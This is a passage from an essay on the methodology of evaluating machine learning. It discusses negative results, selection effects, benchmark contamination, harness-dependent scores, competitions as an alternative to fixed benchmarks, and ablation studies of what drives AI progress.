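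Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, make the fullest case for publishing failures. They argue mainly that when nobody reports that an idea failed, other groups waste money and computing time trying it again. They also point out that some negative results have been very productive. A 1994 paper showed why recurrent networks have trouble learning from events far back in a sequence, and this led to the LSTM three years later. But that paper was about a weakness in an established method, and Karl and colleagues concede that such papers already get published more easily than reports of new methods that didn't work. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) adds a newer argument, that AI systems meant to do science learn from the published literature and will pick up its bias toward success.

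According to *Reproducibility* (2025), researchers seldom write up failures because doing so takes time from other work, journals often reject the result, and few people cite it. But correcting for selection requires only the scores of the failed attempts, not a full paper, and a table in an appendix or a public log would be enough.

Another objection is that a failure carries little information, because there are many ways to do a thing badly and ruling out one of them leaves the rest. A method may also have failed because of poor tuning or a bug. Karl and colleagues reply that wins can come from lucky settings or hand-picked datasets too, and that careful reviewers should catch both. This is only partly right, because one failure can't rule a method out the way one working example can show that it works, and most bugs make scores worse. The training run in Rahimi's alchemy talk broke because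 of a change in how the software rounded numbers, and a paper that blamed the training method would have misled readers. So a negative result needs more checking than a win before anyone concludes that the idea is bad, but researchers can log an attempt and its score without drawing that conclusion.

Karl and colleagues also disagree with the 2018 paper about whether to require authors to describe what went wrong along the way. They would encourage such descriptions but not reward them, since rewards might lead people to include "fake failures". They prefer to change how reviewers decide. Authors would first submit the idea and the experimental setup without results, and reviewers would make an initial decision before seeing the complete paper. This would stop reviewers from favoring wins in the first round, but authors could still run ten versions beforehand and submit only the setup of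 the one that did best, unless they also had to hand over their notes.

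## What the critique means for claims about AI capability

The standards of 2018 matter more for some claims about AI than for others. The builders of the bird classifier, for example, might claim that the new cropping raised the score, that their program is the best bird classifier available, or that a computer can now name most garden birds from a photograph.

The claim about cropping has to meet the two standards that take the most work to meet. The builders must tune the baseline as hard as their own program, and they must run ablations to show that the cropping produced the gain. The claim that their program is the best requires no ablations, because it doesn't depend on which component produced the gain. It requires rivals tuned with equal effort, a lead larger than the noise, and a record of how many versions the builders tried in private.

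The claim that a program can name garden birds needs no baseline. A program that correctly names the birds in 92% of new photographs can do so even if a well-tuned older program manages 91.5%. The claim does need sanity checks, to show that the program recognizes the birds and not the feeders they sit on, and sliced analysis, to show which birds it can name. Sculley and his colleagues were mostly concerned with why methods work, so their critique weakens claims about causes the most and claims about ability the least. Lin confused the two kinds of claim when he treated weak baselines as evidence against neural search in general, and he had to recant within a year.

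### One proof or a success rate

Mathematics has the clearest examples of results that show ability without comparison to a baseline. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he said he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that if a function built from polynomials passes a certain test, another such function can undo it. To check the counterexample, a reader needs only to confirm that the function passes the test and sends two different points to the same place. This check doesn't require a comparison with an older program. A lucky score can overstate a model's ability, but a correct proof, including one that software such as Lean has checked line by line, is still correct if it was the only success in a thousand tries.

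Measuring how often a system succeeds requires a count of every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They draw on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that people announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. A proof by itself therefore doesn't show that a model could have found it alone. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, giving each system $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled about two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems settled none. Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty, so the rate on a random open problem could be higher.

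First Proof (2026) also reports every result. In October its organizers gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the anonymized answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, which is built on it, solved nine. Ten problems are enough to show that AI can solve some research problems, but too few to rank the two systems. Even if ProofCouncil solved all seven problems that Astra did, the two systems would differ on only two problems, and when two equally good systems differ on two problems, the same system solves both half of the time.

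How attempts are counted can also change a score greatly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the best single run solved 29% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. The 29% figure is the relevant one for a user who asks once and has to trust the answer, while 57% is closer to what a user could get by asking many times and checking each answer.

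### Gains too large for luck

Xu and colleagues estimated that selection inflated top scores by less than four points on each benchmark they examined, and some recent gains are far larger.

In July 2025 the best score on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems, was 6.3%, and most leading models scored zero, according to Wolf (2025) in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds to 98%. The original tier had only 48 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so its scores were noisy, with a standard error of up to 7.2 points. But the best score rose by 91 points, while on a test of that length the best of a thousand equally good models with independent scores would overstate its true score by about 23 points on average.

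Epoch revised the tier between the two scores, which may have made some difference. But scores were already climbing on the original version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 38% of those problems when given ten tries. It solved one problem after it seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the new mathematics the author had meant to require.

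Contamination is a more serious worry than luck, because OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. But contamination probably doesn't explain the First Proof results, because the organizers published the problems and human solutions only after the systems had finished.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, which still fell short on most of the projects. The gain is about ten times the largest selection effect that Xu and colleagues estimated, so luck can't account for it.

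### Badly equipped models

Poor tuning can also make a model look worse than it is. In the 2018 examples this usually happened to the baseline, but now it often happens to the model being tested, because a language model's score depends on the prompt, the time allowed and the harness (the software that passes it the task and carries out its actions). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, using the standard harness from the foundation that runs the test. With a different set-up, called a provider adapter, it scored 99.9%, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes. OpenAI's announcement highlighted only the higher figure.

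A shared harness may be a less fair way to rank models than it looks, because it may suit some models better than others, just as copying one program's hyperparameters into all the others does not tune them equally. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do, provided that the adapter does none of the reasoning. Removing the adapter's functions one at a time could test this.

Better equipment can also be expensive. ProofCouncil's two extra solutions came at a total cost of $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Because equipment matters so much, a failure is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have needed a better prompt.

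### What happened when researchers reused tests

Thousands of papers have used the same few test sets, so models may have overfit to them. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures closely. They then ran a broad range of existing models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10.

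But the order of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The highest-scoring models therefore had a larger lead on the new test, when they should have lost some of it if researchers had been fitting their models to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably just slightly harder.

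Roelofs and another group of co-authors found something similar the same year on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. While teams work, they see their scores and a public ranking based on one part of the test data. The organizers decide the final ranking on another part that stays hidden. The public ranking predicted the final one very well, even with thousands of teams. In their 2025 paper on competitions, Sculley and colleagues say this research deeply surprised them.

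The rankings were more reliable than the scores. The share of photographs a program could recognize depended heavily on how people had chosen the photographs, but a claim that one program beat another was usually correct.

### Contamination and the return of contests

The builders of those image classifiers knew what was in the training data, but nobody can be as sure about a language model trained on much of the internet. Sculley and colleagues now consider contamination and other leaks the main danger in testing such models, and report that every major language model they tried contained detailed information about Kaggle's standard test sets. They suggest treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it over the internet to a model. Under that rule, any published benchmark counts as leaked, so they would give up some reproducibility and replace fixed benchmarks with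 a steady supply of new tasks.

They prefer to draw on competitions in which the answers don't yet exist when the teams build their models. In one, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organizers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. Another freezes the entries for three months and then tests them on software problems that people reported in the meantime.

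The 2025 paper's support for competitions is mostly compatible with Sculley's 2018 complaint that researchers treated experiments as contests, because the two concern different claims. A competition on new tasks can show fairly which entry does best and what it can do. Its leaderboard also lists the losers, which supplies the missing count of how many entries the winner was chosen from. But it doesn't show why the winner won, which was the concern in 2018. The 2025 paper suggests that researchers could learn this by comparing results across many competitions, but acknowledges that such studies are extremely rare. Competitions don't remove the winner's curse either, since thousands of teams may finish close together.

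Sculley and colleagues also respond to several objections. Some people think the new benchmarks that appear almost every day are enough, but they reply that publication spoils each one. Others would rely on Chatbot Arena, where users keep asking new questions. Sculley and colleagues welcome this but doubt that anonymous users can replace tests designed by experts. Another objection is that deadlines exclude good ideas that come late. They reply that combining the entries to a competition hardly ever improves on the best ones, so there is little left to find. This reply is weak because all of those entries date from before the deadline. The most radical objection is that only performance in real use counts. They reply that if every company tested models only for itself, the field would lose shared knowledge of why models succeed or fail.

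All eleven authors did this work at Kaggle, and Kaggle belongs to Google, which makes models that Kaggle competitions might rank. The paper discloses both facts. Its case against fixed benchmarks is strong regardless of who makes it, but its argument for using platforms like Kaggle instead deserves more doubt. Kaggle's most secure format runs each entry on an isolated system with no network access, so companies would have to hand over their models, and those with leading closed models may not want to.

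### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

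Breaking down errors by type is a modern version of sliced analysis. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Someone who needed a model mainly to read dials could not learn of this weakness from an overall score of 97%.

Kelly and colleagues built each group from a starting question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and they kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. The 86% is therefore not a success rate for easy questions in general.

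### What drives AI progress

Claims about why AI has improved need ablations more than any other claims do, and good ablations are scarce. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He has seen far more of the evidence than outsiders have, but a company's successive models differ in design, data, training and size simultaneously, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause.

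Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that the same performance took 1/22,000 as much computing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain by changing one component of a small Transformer at a time. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the LSTM, predicts a factor of 21.7, but the changes together gave only 7.9. This gap illustrates why "Winner's Curse?" recommended testing changes in combination as well as alone.

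Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eight times to 29 times as Gundlach and colleagues raised the performance target. By extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from two changes, the Transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data. They extrapolated a long way, from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and they concede that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. They based their LSTM on the work of Melis and colleagues, who had overturned an earlier ranking by tuning an LSTM properly.

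The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs increases by about 63% a year as the models grow, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han (2026) did. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models with combinations of public recipes and public datasets from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues' study, since the Transformer was already in use by 2019. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main value of better recipes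 was to make very large training runs possible. An ablation at one small model size would not show that benefit.

Both studies leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3 comes close to isolating its effect. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning, but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, although o3 also spends longer reasoning before it answers. Progress in pretraining has also sped up. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from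 2022 to 2025. Neither study covers training recipes or data from 2026.

Some causes cannot be isolated by any ablation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share below half. Measuring the shares directly would require repeating Anthropic's year, once without the AI and once without the extra computing power.
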